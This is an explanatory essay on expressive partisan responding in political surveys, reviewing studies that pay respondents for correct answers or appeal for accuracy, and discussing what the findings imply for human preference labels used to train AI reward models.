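# Expressive responding in surveys and what it means for human preference labels

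## Partisan survey answers and human preference labels

Expressive responding means giving survey answers that are more partisan than one's actual beliefs. Political scientists in the United States have studied it for about twenty years, mostly with factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. People who dislike that president are more likely to say it rose than people who like him, and researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether they believe it.

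Companies that build AI systems pay people to say which of two outputs is better, then train the systems on their answers. Someone who adjusts an answer about unemployment to suit their party might do the same when judging a chatbot's reply. Dozens of experiments have studied this behavior directly in surveys, but few have tested it in preference labels, so most claims about the labels are inferences.

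### One gap, two readings

In March 2010 the polling firm Harris Interactive asked American adults whether each of several statements about President Barack Obama was true. Forty-five percent of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said he was born outside the United States. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) begins with these figures. Obama was born in Hawaii, so taken at face value, the answers mean that nearly half of Republicans were wrong about a matter of public record.

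The people who marked "true" may have believed what the statement said about where Obama was born. Or many of them may have had no firm view and marked "true" because the statement insulted a president they opposed. We can't tell from the 45% figure whether people believe different things or only say different things.

The figure is questionable. In *Gauging Republican beliefs about Obama*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Selby (2012) pointed out that Harris drew its respondents from people who had volunteered for online surveys, and that the statements about Obama were a series of accusations, including that he was a socialist and that he wanted the terrorists to win. Gary Langer, then polling director at ABC News, objected that the opening phrase, "some things people have said", gave the accusations credibility without presenting the other side. The chairman of the Harris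 Poll defended true-or-false questions as standard practice but acknowledged that including some favorable statements might have drawn fewer hostile answers. Other national polls put the share of Republicans who said Obama was born abroad between 14% and 43%. The polls with the highest and lowest shares were taken only weeks apart in the spring of 2011. Obama released his long-form birth certificate at the end of that April, so part of the drop may be because people learned from it.

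Few people doubt that a gap exists, on this question and on many others. The dispute is over what it consists of.

### Bartels and the perceptual reading

The best-known case for taking such gaps at face value is *Beyond the Running Tally*, by the political scientist Larry Bartels (2002). Bartels used the 1988 National Election Study, an academic survey whose interviewers asked whether unemployment and inflation had gotten better, stayed about the same or gotten worse since 1980. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, had been president for nearly all of that time, but neither question mentioned him. Over that period, unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% and inflation from 13.5% to 4.1%.

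In 1988, more than half of the people who called themselves strong Democrats said inflation had gotten worse. Fewer than 8% of them gave the correct answer, "much better", compared with 47% of strong Republicans. The pattern reversed in 2000, at the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, when strong Republicans were less likely than strong Democrats to say that the economy had improved and the budget deficit had shrunk. Still, strong partisans on both sides agreed in 1988 that the deficit had grown and defense spending had risen, and in 2000 even most strong Republicans thought the economy had improved under Clinton.

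Bartels argued that when Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether inflation went up or down, the gap must come from biased perception. A gap in how they evaluate a president can come from taste instead, because Republicans may simply like what Republican presidents do. He used an analogy from two critics of the idea of partisan bias. If half the students in a dormitory like Mexican food and half do not, mixed reviews on taco day do not show that anyone's perception is faulty. Taste cannot explain a disagreement about inflation, though. Democrats and Republicans might have meant different things by "inflation" or "worse", but he dismissed that explanation as a "just-so story". On this view, party loyalty acts as a screen between a person and the world, making people less likely to take in good news under the other party's president.

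The difference between an evaluation and a fact also matters when reading current polls. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that 36% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats rated the economy excellent or good in October 2026. In September 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, the figures were 10% and 41%. By April 2025, three months after a Republican took over, they were 36% and 11%. A change this fast looks partisan, but some respondents may have been rating what they expected the new government to do. There is also no official value for a "good" economy, so these answers are harder to interpret than answers to Bartels's inflation question, which can be checked against official figures.

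The elimination leaves out respondents who have noticed that inflation fell but say it rose. Bullock and colleagues put this possibility at the center of their account. A survey answer that makes one's own party look good (a congenial answer) can bring a small satisfaction whether or not it is true, much as a fan enjoys insisting that the home team has the better players. They call this satisfaction an expressive benefit, and an ordinary survey gives respondents little reason to forgo it, since a wrong answer carries no penalty. Respondents may knowingly misreport, or their reasoning may be biased as they answer, so that they believe the result for the moment. Bartels's data cannot distinguish either of these from a lasting false belief, because all his respondents answered under ordinary survey conditions, with no reason to prefer the truth to the flattering answer.

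For years, journalists, pollsters and many scholars nonetheless usually took partisan differences in survey answers as differences in belief, according to the literature review in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019). The polling firm Harris explicitly told its readers that its percentages were the shares of adults who believed the statements.

Whether they were right matters a good deal, because one of the stronger defenses of democracy relies on what political scientists call retrospective voting. Voters notice whether things went well or badly and reward or punish the people in office, which they can do without following policy debates. This fails if voters cannot see the record. Bullock and Lenz give the example of voters who oppose taxes and believe that an incumbent raised them when he in fact cut them. Those voters cannot reward him for doing what they wanted. Bullock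 and colleagues note that politicians who expect such mistakes also have less reason to produce good results.

If the partisan gap in survey answers is mostly expressive responding, the outlook is better, because voters know more than their answers suggest. How much better is less clear, since a person who denies good news to an interviewer out of party loyalty may well disregard the same news when voting.

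### How researchers measure a partisan gap

To compare questions about unemployment with questions about war deaths or birthplaces, researchers put all the answers on one scale. They assign 0 to the answer they judge most favorable to Republicans and 1 to the answer they judge most favorable to Democrats, and space the remaining options evenly between. The partisan gap is the average score among Democrats minus the average score among Republicans. A positive gap means that members of each party lean toward the answers that favor their own party.

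Take the 1988 unemployment question with its five options. Since a Republican had been president, "much better" scores 0 and "much worse" scores 1. Suppose four people answer:

| Respondent | Party | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Democrat | somewhat worse | 0.75 |
| Ben | Democrat | about the same | 0.50 |
| Carol | Republican | somewhat better | 0.25 |
| Dave | Republican | much better | 0.00 |

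The Democrats average 0.625 and the Republicans 0.125, so the gap is 0.5, half the length of the scale. Carol is right, but no one could work that out from the gap, because it measures only how far apart the parties are and not which is nearer the truth.

Now suppose that Ann and Ben both privately think unemployment got somewhat better, but answered as they did to avoid giving Reagan credit. Their beliefs would score 0.25 each. If the two Republicans meant what they said, the gap in belief would be only 0.125, and three quarters of the measured gap would be expression. The survey answers would still be the four in the table, and the measured gap would still be 0.5.

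On a question with two options, the calculation reduces to a difference in percentages, so the Harris figures give a gap of 0.37. Bartels scored answers from −1 to +1, a scale twice as long, so his gaps must be halved for comparison. His 1988 gaps between strong Democrats and strong Republicans then come to about 0.36 for unemployment and 0.32 for inflation. These gaps are large. Bullock and Lenz review a study of every factual question about past conditions in the presidential-year election surveys from 1988 to 2008, in which the mean gap was 15 points and the median was 12. In the first experiment of Bullock and colleagues, respondents who received no special inducement showed an average gap of 0.118 on the eight questions where the parties clearly differed. The often-cited birthplace question is therefore a poor guide to the usual size of partisan gaps.

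Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023), in *A Measurement Gap*, measured the partisan gap as how much more often people chose the correct answer when it suited their party than when it did not. They asked nine questions, including one about Obama's birthplace, and randomly varied the wording. The gap was 35 percentage points when the questions were written like those in commercial polls, with no "don't know" option and a sentence reporting that some people believe the false claim. Removing that sentence made no real difference (38 points). The versions that let people say "don't know" reduced the gap to 21 or 22 points.

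That result bears on the Harris poll. Langer criticized the phrase that introduced the accusations, but the forced choice between "true" and "false" may have distorted the answers more. People who have no idea still have to choose one, and they tend to choose the answer that favors their own party.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The AI questionnaire looks quite different. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt that someone might send to a chatbot, such as a request to explain the effects of a minimum wage, along with two replies. The rater picks the better reply and moves on to the next pair. The recorded choice is a preference label. Some projects instead ask for a score on a single reply, which also counts as a preference label.

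Developers want a language model to do well on prompts no rater has seen, so they need a way to extend the raters' labels to new prompts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies earn high predicted scores.

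The reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reward, written r. A common way to connect these numbers to raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two replies, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. If reply A has a reward of 2 and reply B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose A. Equal rewards give a P of 0.5. P depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

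Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. The developers adjust the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. If 73 of 100 raters preferred A, the two rewards end up about 1 apart. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so 73 raters who found A clearer and 73 who liked A's politics produce the same difference in reward.

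In the last step, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers change the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The reward model scores an enormous number of replies in place of the raters, who will never read them. If a feature of the replies reliably predicted the raters' choices, the language model tends to produce more of it, even if it is unrelated to quality.

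All of this assumes that the labels are preferences. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers assume that each rater has a preference between the replies, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the signal when they disagree. They accept that this is reasonable when one reply is plainly better. They are more doubtful about judgments of political neutrality, harm or controversial advice, where a rater may have no settled opinion and answer anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

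A rater with strong loyalties presents a different problem from a rater with no opinion, though both problems can arise on the same prompts. One could compute a partisan gap for labels as for survey answers. If 60% of Democratic raters and 35% of Republican raters chose reply A on the minimum wage, the gap would be 0.25. This gap would be harder to interpret than Bartels's, because survey answers about inflation between 1980 and 1988 can be checked against government statistics, and there is no comparable record of which reply about the minimum wage is better. The two groups might sincerely want different things from an answer, in which case nobody has misreported anything. They might also privately agree on which reply is clearer and more accurate, but click on the one that sounds like their side.

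A rater usually earns the same fee whichever response they choose. A preference label is thus much like a mark beside "true" on the Harris list, since both come from people who have loyalties and no financial stake in their answer. This makes it unclear what the label measures.

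## Why people give partisan answers they doubt

Suppose a Democrat in 1988 suspects that unemployment fell under Reagan but tells an interviewer that it rose. She gives up the satisfaction of answering honestly and gets the expressive benefit of an answer that favors her party. Bullock and colleagues expressed this trade-off in a small mathematical model and built their experiments around it. The model predicts when money should change an answer, and that some people will give a partisan answer they don't believe even when a correct one would earn them money.

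### What an answer is worth

The model covers a question with two possible answers, one flattering to Democrats and the other to Republicans. Everyone agrees on which is which. The value of an answer r to a respondent is:

value of r = (1 + I) p(r) + c·e(r)

Here p(r) is the respondent's estimate of the probability that answer r is correct. Bullock and colleagues assume that the value of honesty equals p(r), so it is 1 for an answer the respondent is sure of and 0.5 for one they think is equally likely to be right or wrong. I is the payment for a correct answer, which the respondent expects to receive with probability p(r). The last term is the expressive benefit, where c measures how much the respondent values cheering for their party and can be any number from zero up, and e(r) is 1 for the congenial answer and 0 for the other.

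All of these terms are measured relative to how much the respondent values honesty. If I is 1, the money matters as much to the respondent as the satisfaction of giving an answer they are certain of. That might take ten cents for one person and twenty dollars for another.

From here on, p by itself means the chance that the respondent gives to the congenial answer. The other answer then has a chance of 1 − p, and the two values are:

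congenial answer: (1 + I)p + c

other answer: (1 + I)(1 − p)

The respondent picks whichever answer is worth more to them, so they give the congenial answer when c is at least (1 + I)(1 − 2p). Without payment, I = 0 and the threshold is c* = 1 − 2p.

People who think the congenial answer is probably true (p above 0.5) have a negative threshold, so they give that answer whether or not they enjoy cheering or are paid. When p is below 0.5, the threshold is positive and rises with doubt. Without payment, someone who thinks the congenial answer has a 40% chance of being true needs a c of 0.2 to choose it, while someone who thinks it has a 10% chance needs 0.8. A payment multiplies these thresholds by 1 + I.

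### Two Democrats and a payment

Ann and Ben, the two invented Democrats who did not want to give Reagan credit, now have to say whether unemployment rose or fell. Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that it rose, and she likes cheering for her party (c = 0.6). Ben, who is close to guessing, puts the chance at 45% and cares less about cheering (c = 0.3).

| Answer | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
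| "Rose", no payment | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| "Fell", no payment | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| "Rose", I = 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| "Fell", I = 1 | 1.40 | 1.10 |

Without payment, Ann and Ben both say "rose". With payment, Ann switches to "fell" but Ben doesn't, although he cares only half as much about cheering as she does. Switching raises Ann's chance of collecting the money from 30% to 70%. It would raise Ben's from 45% to 55%, too little to make up for the expressive benefit he would lose.

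Rearranging the threshold shows that the payment each needs must exceed c/(1 − 2p) − 1, which is 0.5 for Ann and 2 for Ben. If Ben put the chance at 49%, he would need more than 14. At 50%, no payment is large enough, because "fell" is no more likely to earn the money than "rose".

Suppose Carol, a Republican, agrees with Ann that there is a 70% chance that unemployment fell. Carol says "fell" because she believes it and it flatters her party. Without payment, the partisan gap between their answers is 1, the largest possible, although their beliefs are identical. With payment for correct answers, Ann also says "fell" and the gap disappears. If both had thought the chances were even, the slightest preference for favoring their own party would have led them to give opposite answers, and no payment for correct answers could have made them agree.

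### Paying people to admit they don't know

For people like Ben, Bullock and colleagues add a "don't know" answer that also earns money. Its value is fixed at V + Idk, where V is the satisfaction of admitting ignorance and Idk is the payment. In their illustration, V is 0.5 and Idk is 0.75, for a total of 1.25. Ben chooses "don't know" because both of his other answers are worth less to him. Ann still says "fell", which is worth 1.40 to her.

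Two comparisons determine who says "don't know". It has to be worth more than the uncongenial answer, (1 + I)(1 − p), which with these numbers means that p must be above 0.375. It also has to be worth more than the congenial answer, (1 + I)p + c. Setting the two equal gives the boundary:

c = V + Idk − (1 + I)p

With the same numbers, the boundary is c = 1.25 − 2p. Ben's p is 0.45, so his boundary is 0.35, and his c of 0.3 is just below it.

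The 2013 working paper gives a different formula for this boundary, (V + Idk) / (p(1 + I)), which does not follow from the paper's own values. The correct boundary involves a subtraction. Under the paper's formula, a Democrat who is certain that unemployment rose, and whose c is 0.5, would say "don't know" for 1.25 instead of giving an answer worth 2.5. The experiments do not rely on the formula, and the model is in an appendix in the version that Bullock and colleagues published in 2015.

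Huber and Gerber (2018), in *What Ordinary Survey Data Can (and Cannot) Tell us About Partisans' Views*, compare the "don't know" payment to the old scoring rule of the SAT, the American college admission test, which penalized wrong guesses. The comparison is apt, but a penalty for guessing also deters honest guessers. Take a Democrat who has no taste for partisan cheering and thinks there is a 60% chance that unemployment rose. With I at 1, her answer is worth 1.20, so she too takes the 1.25 for "don't know". When researchers pay for "don't know" and the partisan gap shrinks, some of the people who switched to "don't know" may have had a weak but honest opinion.

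### Why a gap can survive payment

In the model, the gap that remains after payment can include partisan cheering as well as real disagreement. Suppose three Democrats, Ben, Erin and Frank, still say "rose" when I is 1. Erin thinks there is an 80% chance that unemployment rose and has no interest in cheering. Frank thinks the chance is only 20%, but his c is 1.5, so "rose" is worth 1.9 to him and "fell" only 1.6.

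A researcher sees the same answer, "rose", from Erin, Frank and Ben. Erin's answer comes from a different belief. She expects "rose" to win any payment for a correct answer, so such a payment gives her no reason to change it. Frank gets a strong expressive benefit from his answer and would change it only if the payment exceeded 1.5. Ben is uncertain and would admit that he doesn't know if he were paid to do so. Bullock and colleagues therefore treat the effect of their own modest payments as a lower bound on expressive responding.

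This reasoning applies only when researchers can pay respondents for a correct answer. Huber and Gerber warn that the technique works only for verifiable facts, so it can't be used for most preference labels.

### Lying, or reasoning toward the answer one wants

So far we have treated p as fixed. Ann knows what she thinks about unemployment and decides whether to say it. If she says something else, she is misreporting, which researchers also call partisan cheerleading. But few people have an unemployment figure ready. When someone asks, they put an answer together from whatever comes to mind, and party loyalty can influence what that is.

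Roy, a hypothetical Republican, is taking a survey in 2024. He thinks Joe Biden, the Democratic president, has done a bad job. From what he sees around him, the economy is in decent shape, but he doesn't credit Biden for that. When the survey asks whether unemployment has gone up, Roy says it has.

If Roy is misreporting, he thinks of the people he knows who found work easily and concludes that unemployment probably fell, but says that it rose because he doesn't want to say anything good about Biden. If he is making a congenial inference, the question makes him think of everything Biden has done wrong and not of his friends with new jobs, so he concludes that unemployment probably rose and reports that conclusion accurately. Bullock and Lenz use "congenial inference" for two processes. People may search their memory in a biased way, as Roy does in the second case, or they may skip the search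 and follow a rule of thumb, such as giving the answer that makes the other party's president look bad unless the evidence against that answer is overwhelming.

A payment could change Roy's answer in either case. If he was misreporting, the money makes up for the lost expressive benefit, as it did for Ann. If his reasoning was biased, the money may make him think harder and remember his friends. In the model's terms, his p might fall from 0.6 to 0.3 once he is paid, with c at zero throughout. He would then say "rose" without payment and "fell" with it, as Ann did, but without lying either time. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish misreporting from biased reasoning only by comparing paid and unpaid answers.

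People may also give a partisan answer because it is their best guess. Bullock and Lenz describe respondents who know so little that the president's party is the only relevant fact they can think of. Asked how inflation changed under Reagan, a Republican might reason that Republicans usually manage the economy well, so inflation probably fell. A Democrat who thinks Republicans manage it badly might guess that inflation rose. Both are trying to answer correctly. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), exclude such guesses from expressive responding because the respondent is not misrepresenting anything, but they note that some definitions of congenial inference seem to include them.

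The definitions, which Malka and Adelman collected from nine papers, also differ on whether expressive responding must be intentional. The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks describe people who intentionally give researchers false information, whereas Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna count people who root for their team "deliberately or not". Two studies can report different amounts of expressive responding partly because they define it differently.

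If people make up their answers on the spot, it isn't obvious what it would mean to believe one thing and say another. Malka and Adelman address this by looking at what guides people as they form an answer. After years of one-sided news, a respondent may know mostly facts that favor one side and sincerely accept them all, so answering from those facts is not expressive responding. It becomes expressive when he chooses which facts to look for, or stops looking as soon as he finds a suitable one, because he wants to support his side. The distinction makes sense, but it depends on a motive that respondents may not notice in themselves.

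Asking people how sure they are doesn't reliably separate the cases. Malka and Adelman describe a study by Matthew Graham which found that, when the facts were unfavorable to their party, people more often rated their wrong but party-friendly answers as low-certainty guesses than as high-certainty beliefs. That suggests there are many Bens, but it doesn't show how many of them are cheering, since an honest guesser would also report low certainty. High certainty isn't a reliable test either, because people who choose an answer to support their side can claim to be sure of it for the same reason.

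*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Graham studied respondents' reasoning. In April and May 2025, he asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet published and to write down their thoughts before answering. He offered a randomly chosen group $2 for a correct prediction. If money makes people reason in a less partisan way, the paid group should have written more balanced notes. Paid respondents spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look things up, but their notes differed little from those of the unpaid group. The partisan gap was also similar, at 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The notes are therefore limited evidence about congenial inference. If payment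 had shrunk the gap, more balanced notes would suggest that it had changed people's reasoning, while unchanged notes would suggest that unpaid respondents had misreported their beliefs.

Some scholars have called expressive responding good news for democracy because it means voters know more than they say. This is less reassuring if Roy convinced himself while answering the survey, because he may do the same when he votes. Malka and Adelman are skeptical even when paying people changes what they report. In their view, reported facts are often interchangeable justifications for an unchanged loyalty, so a partisan who gives up one justification can find another.

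### Answering a different question

Another reason Roy might have said that unemployment rose is that he had no other chance in the survey to say what he thinks of Biden. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker call this response substitution. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) explains it with the example of a diner who enjoys her meal but gets poor service. The restaurant's questionnaire covers only the food, so she rates the food badly to complain about the service.

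Gal and Rucker tested the idea in three experiments, none of them political. In one, volunteers read about two women who each spent $250 on a fondue dinner for friends. Jane took her friends to a restaurant, while Anne bought a fondue set that she never used again. The volunteers thought Anne was wasteful, and they rated her intelligence lower when that question came first than when they had already rated her wastefulness. Once they had said she was wasteful, they no longer used the intelligence question to say so.

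In another experiment, volunteers judged the quality of a snack bar from pictures. Some learned that its maker behaved morally, and others that it behaved immorally. Only some knew they could add comments at the end. Those who did not expect to comment let their opinion of the company affect their rating of the product. The effect was stronger among people who said a company's morals mattered to them when they shopped.

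The distortion can also raise ratings. In the last experiment, volunteers imagined excellent food and service at a newly renovated restaurant, then rated its décor and lighting. Among those who thought the rating would probably convey their opinion of the whole restaurant, volunteers who did not expect to comment gave higher scores than those who did.

All three experiments used imagined dinners or pictures of products, so they show that response substitution happens but not how common it is when people answer questions about things they have experienced. A political example comes from the 2017 Senate election in Alabama, where several women accused the Republican candidate, Moore, of sexual misconduct. When a poll asked whether the allegations made people more or less likely to support him, more evangelical Christians chose "more" than "less". Graham and Coppock (2021) argue that such questions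 exaggerate how much news changes people's minds, partly because respondents use them to express how much they support the candidate. A voter who had always backed Moore and still did could choose "more" to express that support, even if the allegations had not increased it.

Response substitution is hard to classify as lying. The diner's rating of the food is false, but it truthfully answers the question she wanted to be asked. Gal suggests that people might even come to believe what they have said, so that someone who knowingly underrates a meal to complain about the waiter may later sincerely remember the meal as bad.

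Payment changes answers by raising I, but the theory suggests that lowering c would also work. If people choose a false answer because it is their only chance to express a view, giving them another chance should lower c. Suppose Ann could first say what she thought of Reagan, and her c for the unemployment question fell from 0.6 to 0.3. That is below her unpaid threshold of 0.4, so she would say "fell" without payment. Political scientists have tested this idea by asking people for their views before asking the factual question.

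### Who the expression is for

An expressive benefit could come from being heard. Roy might say that unemployment rose so that whoever reads the poll will see that Republicans disapprove of Biden. The benefit could also be internal, if he enjoys giving that answer or would feel disloyal giving the other one. If people want to be heard, they should give such answers less often when they think nobody will use them. An internal benefit would remain even in complete privacy.

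Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, measured the expressive benefit of answering by whether people chose to answer questions they could skip. According to Malka and Adelman's summary, the experiment ran in December 2019 and January 2020 with 3,813 Americans from an online panel. Near the end of a survey, respondents could answer five extra questions or go straight to the last one. Before choosing, they saw a randomly assigned example, which was a neutral question on an obscure subject, a question that clearly involved a party or candidate, or a question about a political rumor.

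Overall, 64% chose to continue. The share was 51% or 59% after the two neutral examples, 62% or 77% after the two partisan ones, and between 58% and 70% with the four rumor questions. Graham and Huber conclude that most respondents get an expressive benefit from answering, and that it is greatest for questions that connect easily to party politics. Respondents were randomly assigned an example, so the example caused the difference. But a question about a well-known politician may be more interesting than one about something obscure, and people can enjoy an interesting question without wanting to cheer for their party.

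To test whether people want to be heard, Graham and Huber called the extra questions a "National Poll" for some respondents and a "Test Survey" for others. Someone who wants to send a message should prefer the national poll, whose results might reach the public. The description made no difference to how many people continued. Those who continued could give more than one reason, and 64% said they were curious about what the researchers would ask. Between 33% and 37% chose each of several other reasons, including extra pay and being helpful. Fewer chose standing up for what they believe (26%) or letting other people know what they believe (19%).

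Graham and Huber take this as evidence that expressive responding comes more from internal factors than from a wish to be heard. The results point that way, but a two-word label is a weak treatment, and some respondents may not have noticed it or cared about the difference. The experiment also measures the wish to answer questions at all, which is related to, but not the same as, the wish to give a congenial answer one doubts. Bullock and colleagues' first experiment provides some further support. They promised respondents that nobody else would see their scores, and the unpaid group still showed a partisan gap. But the researchers would still read the answers, and some of that gap was presumably sincere.

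Graham and Huber also found that people who chose to answer questions about political rumors gave more partisan answers than people who chose not to. A survey that advertises its political content may therefore attract the respondents who most enjoy cheering for their party. The partisan gap among them would be larger than in the general public, even if every question were perfectly worded.

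## Experiments that pay for correct answers

In Bullock and colleagues' model, a small payment for correct answers changes the responses of people who answer to support their party and doubt that their answers are true. They tested this in two experiments, described in a 2013 working paper and published in 2015.

### A raffle for correct answers

In October 2008, Bullock and colleagues asked twelve factual questions in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an internet survey whose sample approximates the US adult population. All 626 participants had 20 seconds for each question and no "don't know" option. About half, chosen at random, were told that each correct answer would earn them one entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The analysis covers the 419 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans.

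The raffle was worth about 17 cents per correct answer. The instructions gave the average chance of winning $200 as about 1 in 100, and Bullock and colleagues assume that participants expected a perfect score to double it. That extra one percentage point was worth $2 across the twelve questions.

Ten of the questions were about party politics, and unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly differed in the expected direction on eight of them. The largest gaps were on the change in casualties in Iraq between 2007 and 2008 and on the economy under Bush. Across the eight questions, the average partisan gap was 0.118 without payment and 0.053 with it, a reduction of 55%. More than half of the gap may therefore come from people who value giving a partisan answer at less than 17 cents.

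That price is only approximate, since people often pay more for a small chance at a large prize than the chance is worth on average. The reduction may also be slightly overstated. Bullock and colleagues chose the eight questions based on the unpaid group's answers, so a question could qualify partly because that group happened to split widely on it. The paid group would not share that chance split, so the gap would seem to shrink even if payment had no effect. But the researchers dropped only two of the ten questions, so the overstatement is probably small.

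Payment also weakened the link between people's answers and their votes. In the unpaid group, participants whose answers were one standard deviation more favorable to Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for Obama, compared with 13 points in the paid group. An unpaid answer about the economy partly expresses support for a candidate, so it predicts votes better than the person's actual view of the economy would. Researchers who use ordinary survey answers to estimate how much economic perceptions affect voting will overestimate the effect.

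### Adding a payment for "don't know"

Bullock and colleagues ran the second experiment in 2012 with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants answered by moving a slider along a scale, again with 20 seconds for each question. Everyone answered five questions before hearing about any payment, then answered the same five again along with two new ones. The researchers could therefore use the first round of answers, which payment could not have affected, to choose the questions with partisan gaps. This avoided the selection problem in the first experiment.

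The control group received a flat 50 cents for the second round. A second group earned a randomly set amount between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group had the same offer and could also choose "don't know" for 20%, 25% or 33% of the reward for a correct answer. The table below shows the results for the 795 Democrats and Republicans. Its last column converts each gap into percentage points on a question about how much unemployment changed under Bush.

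| Payment | Partisan gap | Reduction | Gap in points of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.145 | – | 0.9 |
| Correct answers | 0.058 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Correct answers and "don't know" | 0.028 | about 80% | 0.2 |

Larger payments did not have consistently larger effects. The gap was 56% smaller than in the control group at 10 cents and 80% smaller at $1, but 75 cents reduced it less than 10 cents did. Each amount went to few participants, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a much larger payment would do.

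In the third group, 48% of answers were "don't know". The slider covered a fifth of the scale, and an answer counted as correct if the slider overlapped the true value, so a random placement would be right about one time in five. For participants who earned 20% of the full reward for "don't know", that answer paid the same on average as a random guess. If they could rule out even a fifth of the scale, they would earn more by guessing among the rest. Yet 46% of their answers were "don't know". Bullock and colleagues infer that these participants thought nearly every part of the scale equally likely, though some may simply have preferred a certain payment to a gamble.

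The drop from 0.058 to 0.028 depends on the researchers' decision to give Democrats and Republicans who chose "don't know" the same score, so that those answers added nothing to the gap. When about half of each party's answers are "don't know", the gap falls by about half even if the other answers stay the same. The gap among the remaining answers is roughly 0.054, almost the same as in the group that earned money only for correct answers. Paying for "don't know" therefore led many people to choose it but did not bring the remaining answers closer together. Some of the people who chose it may otherwise have guessed honestly.

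The abstract of the 2015 article also concludes that the gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". It adds that Americans know little about politics but often recognize this.

### Money and a plain request

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two similar experiments on nationally representative samples, both run during Bush's presidency. In 2004, a random group of the 618 participants earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one third of the 1,511 participants earned $2 for each correct answer, and another third read an appeal for accuracy. The appeal explained that the questions had right and wrong answers and asked people to answer "as accurately as you can" because this would make their answers most useful to the researchers.

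Each study had five questions about economic conditions, such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Prior and colleagues classified each answer as correct, a congenial error or an uncongenial error, rather than comparing the two parties' average answers. A Democrat who overstated unemployment under Bush made a congenial error, and one who understated it made an uncongenial error. They measured bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial errors.

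Across the two studies, payment reduced this bias by nearly half, from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Prior and colleagues estimated that it fell by slightly more than half in the published experiments of Bullock and colleagues. The 2008 study also allows a comparison of money with the appeal. The figures in the table are percentages of answers, and the bias row uses unrounded data.

| | No incentive | Appeal | $2 per correct answer |
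|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial errors | 38.3 | 34.9 | 34.1 |
| Correct answers | 33.2 | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| Uncongenial errors | 28.4 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| Bias | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Prior and colleagues conclude that the appeal works as well as money and costs almost nothing, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two are equally effective. The appeal reduced bias by 6.6 points with a standard error of 3.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 13 points. The range for money is similar.

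The appeal also barely changed the share of correct answers. People made fewer errors in their own party's favor and more errors against it, which Prior and colleagues call overcorrection. Someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate can still notice that their first guess conveniently favored their party, and then guess too far in the other direction. This improves the bias score even though the person knows no more than before.

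For people who judge AI outputs, an appeal is more practical than an accuracy payment because it doesn't require an answer key. But this appeal told people that the questions had right answers, and often there isn't one when a rater compares two replies on a political topic. It was also tested only on questions about economic statistics, so it is weak evidence of how a similar appeal would affect preference labels.

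Both incentives reduced partisan bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics. Without incentives, participants who scored higher on a separate test of political knowledge gave more biased answers about the economy. This pattern had puzzled earlier researchers, who expected well-informed people to know the figures. It disappeared when participants were offered money or given an appeal. Prior and colleagues conclude that knowledgeable partisans are more motivated than others to answer in their party's favor, but do not have a more distorted view of the economy. Incentives made no difference to the least knowledgeable participants, who may have had no better answer to give.

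Question wording may also have mattered. For half of the 2008 participants, chosen at random, each question mentioned President Bush. In this group, bias was somewhat higher and the incentives had about half as much effect. Neither result is very certain, and the difference in the incentives' effect could easily be due to chance, but both fit the idea that a reminder of party politics raises the expressive benefit of a congenial answer.

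### Looking answers up and guessing what counts as correct

A payment can shrink a partisan gap even if nobody was hiding a belief, for example by leading people to look up the answer. If paid Democrats and Republicans all search for the unemployment rate, they will all report the same figure, although the unpaid participants may have meant what they said.

Time limits make it harder to look up answers. Bullock and colleagues allowed 20 seconds. Prior and colleagues allowed 60 seconds in 2004 and 45 in 2008, with a second 45 for people who had not yet answered. Bullock and colleagues also asked when Bangladesh became independent and what gold had cost at a certain time. Few people know these facts, but they are quick to find online, so the paid group should have done much better than the unpaid group if its members were looking up answers. The two groups answered about the same share correctly.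 Prior and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they excluded slow answers and people with fast internet connections.

Many participants would also have had to look up answers to produce effects of this size. People who find the official figure have no partisan gap among themselves, so if one in ten paid participants looked up the answers, and they were otherwise typical, the gap would fall by about a tenth. To explain the 55% reduction in Bullock and colleagues' first experiment, more than half of the paid group would have had to find the answers within 20 seconds.

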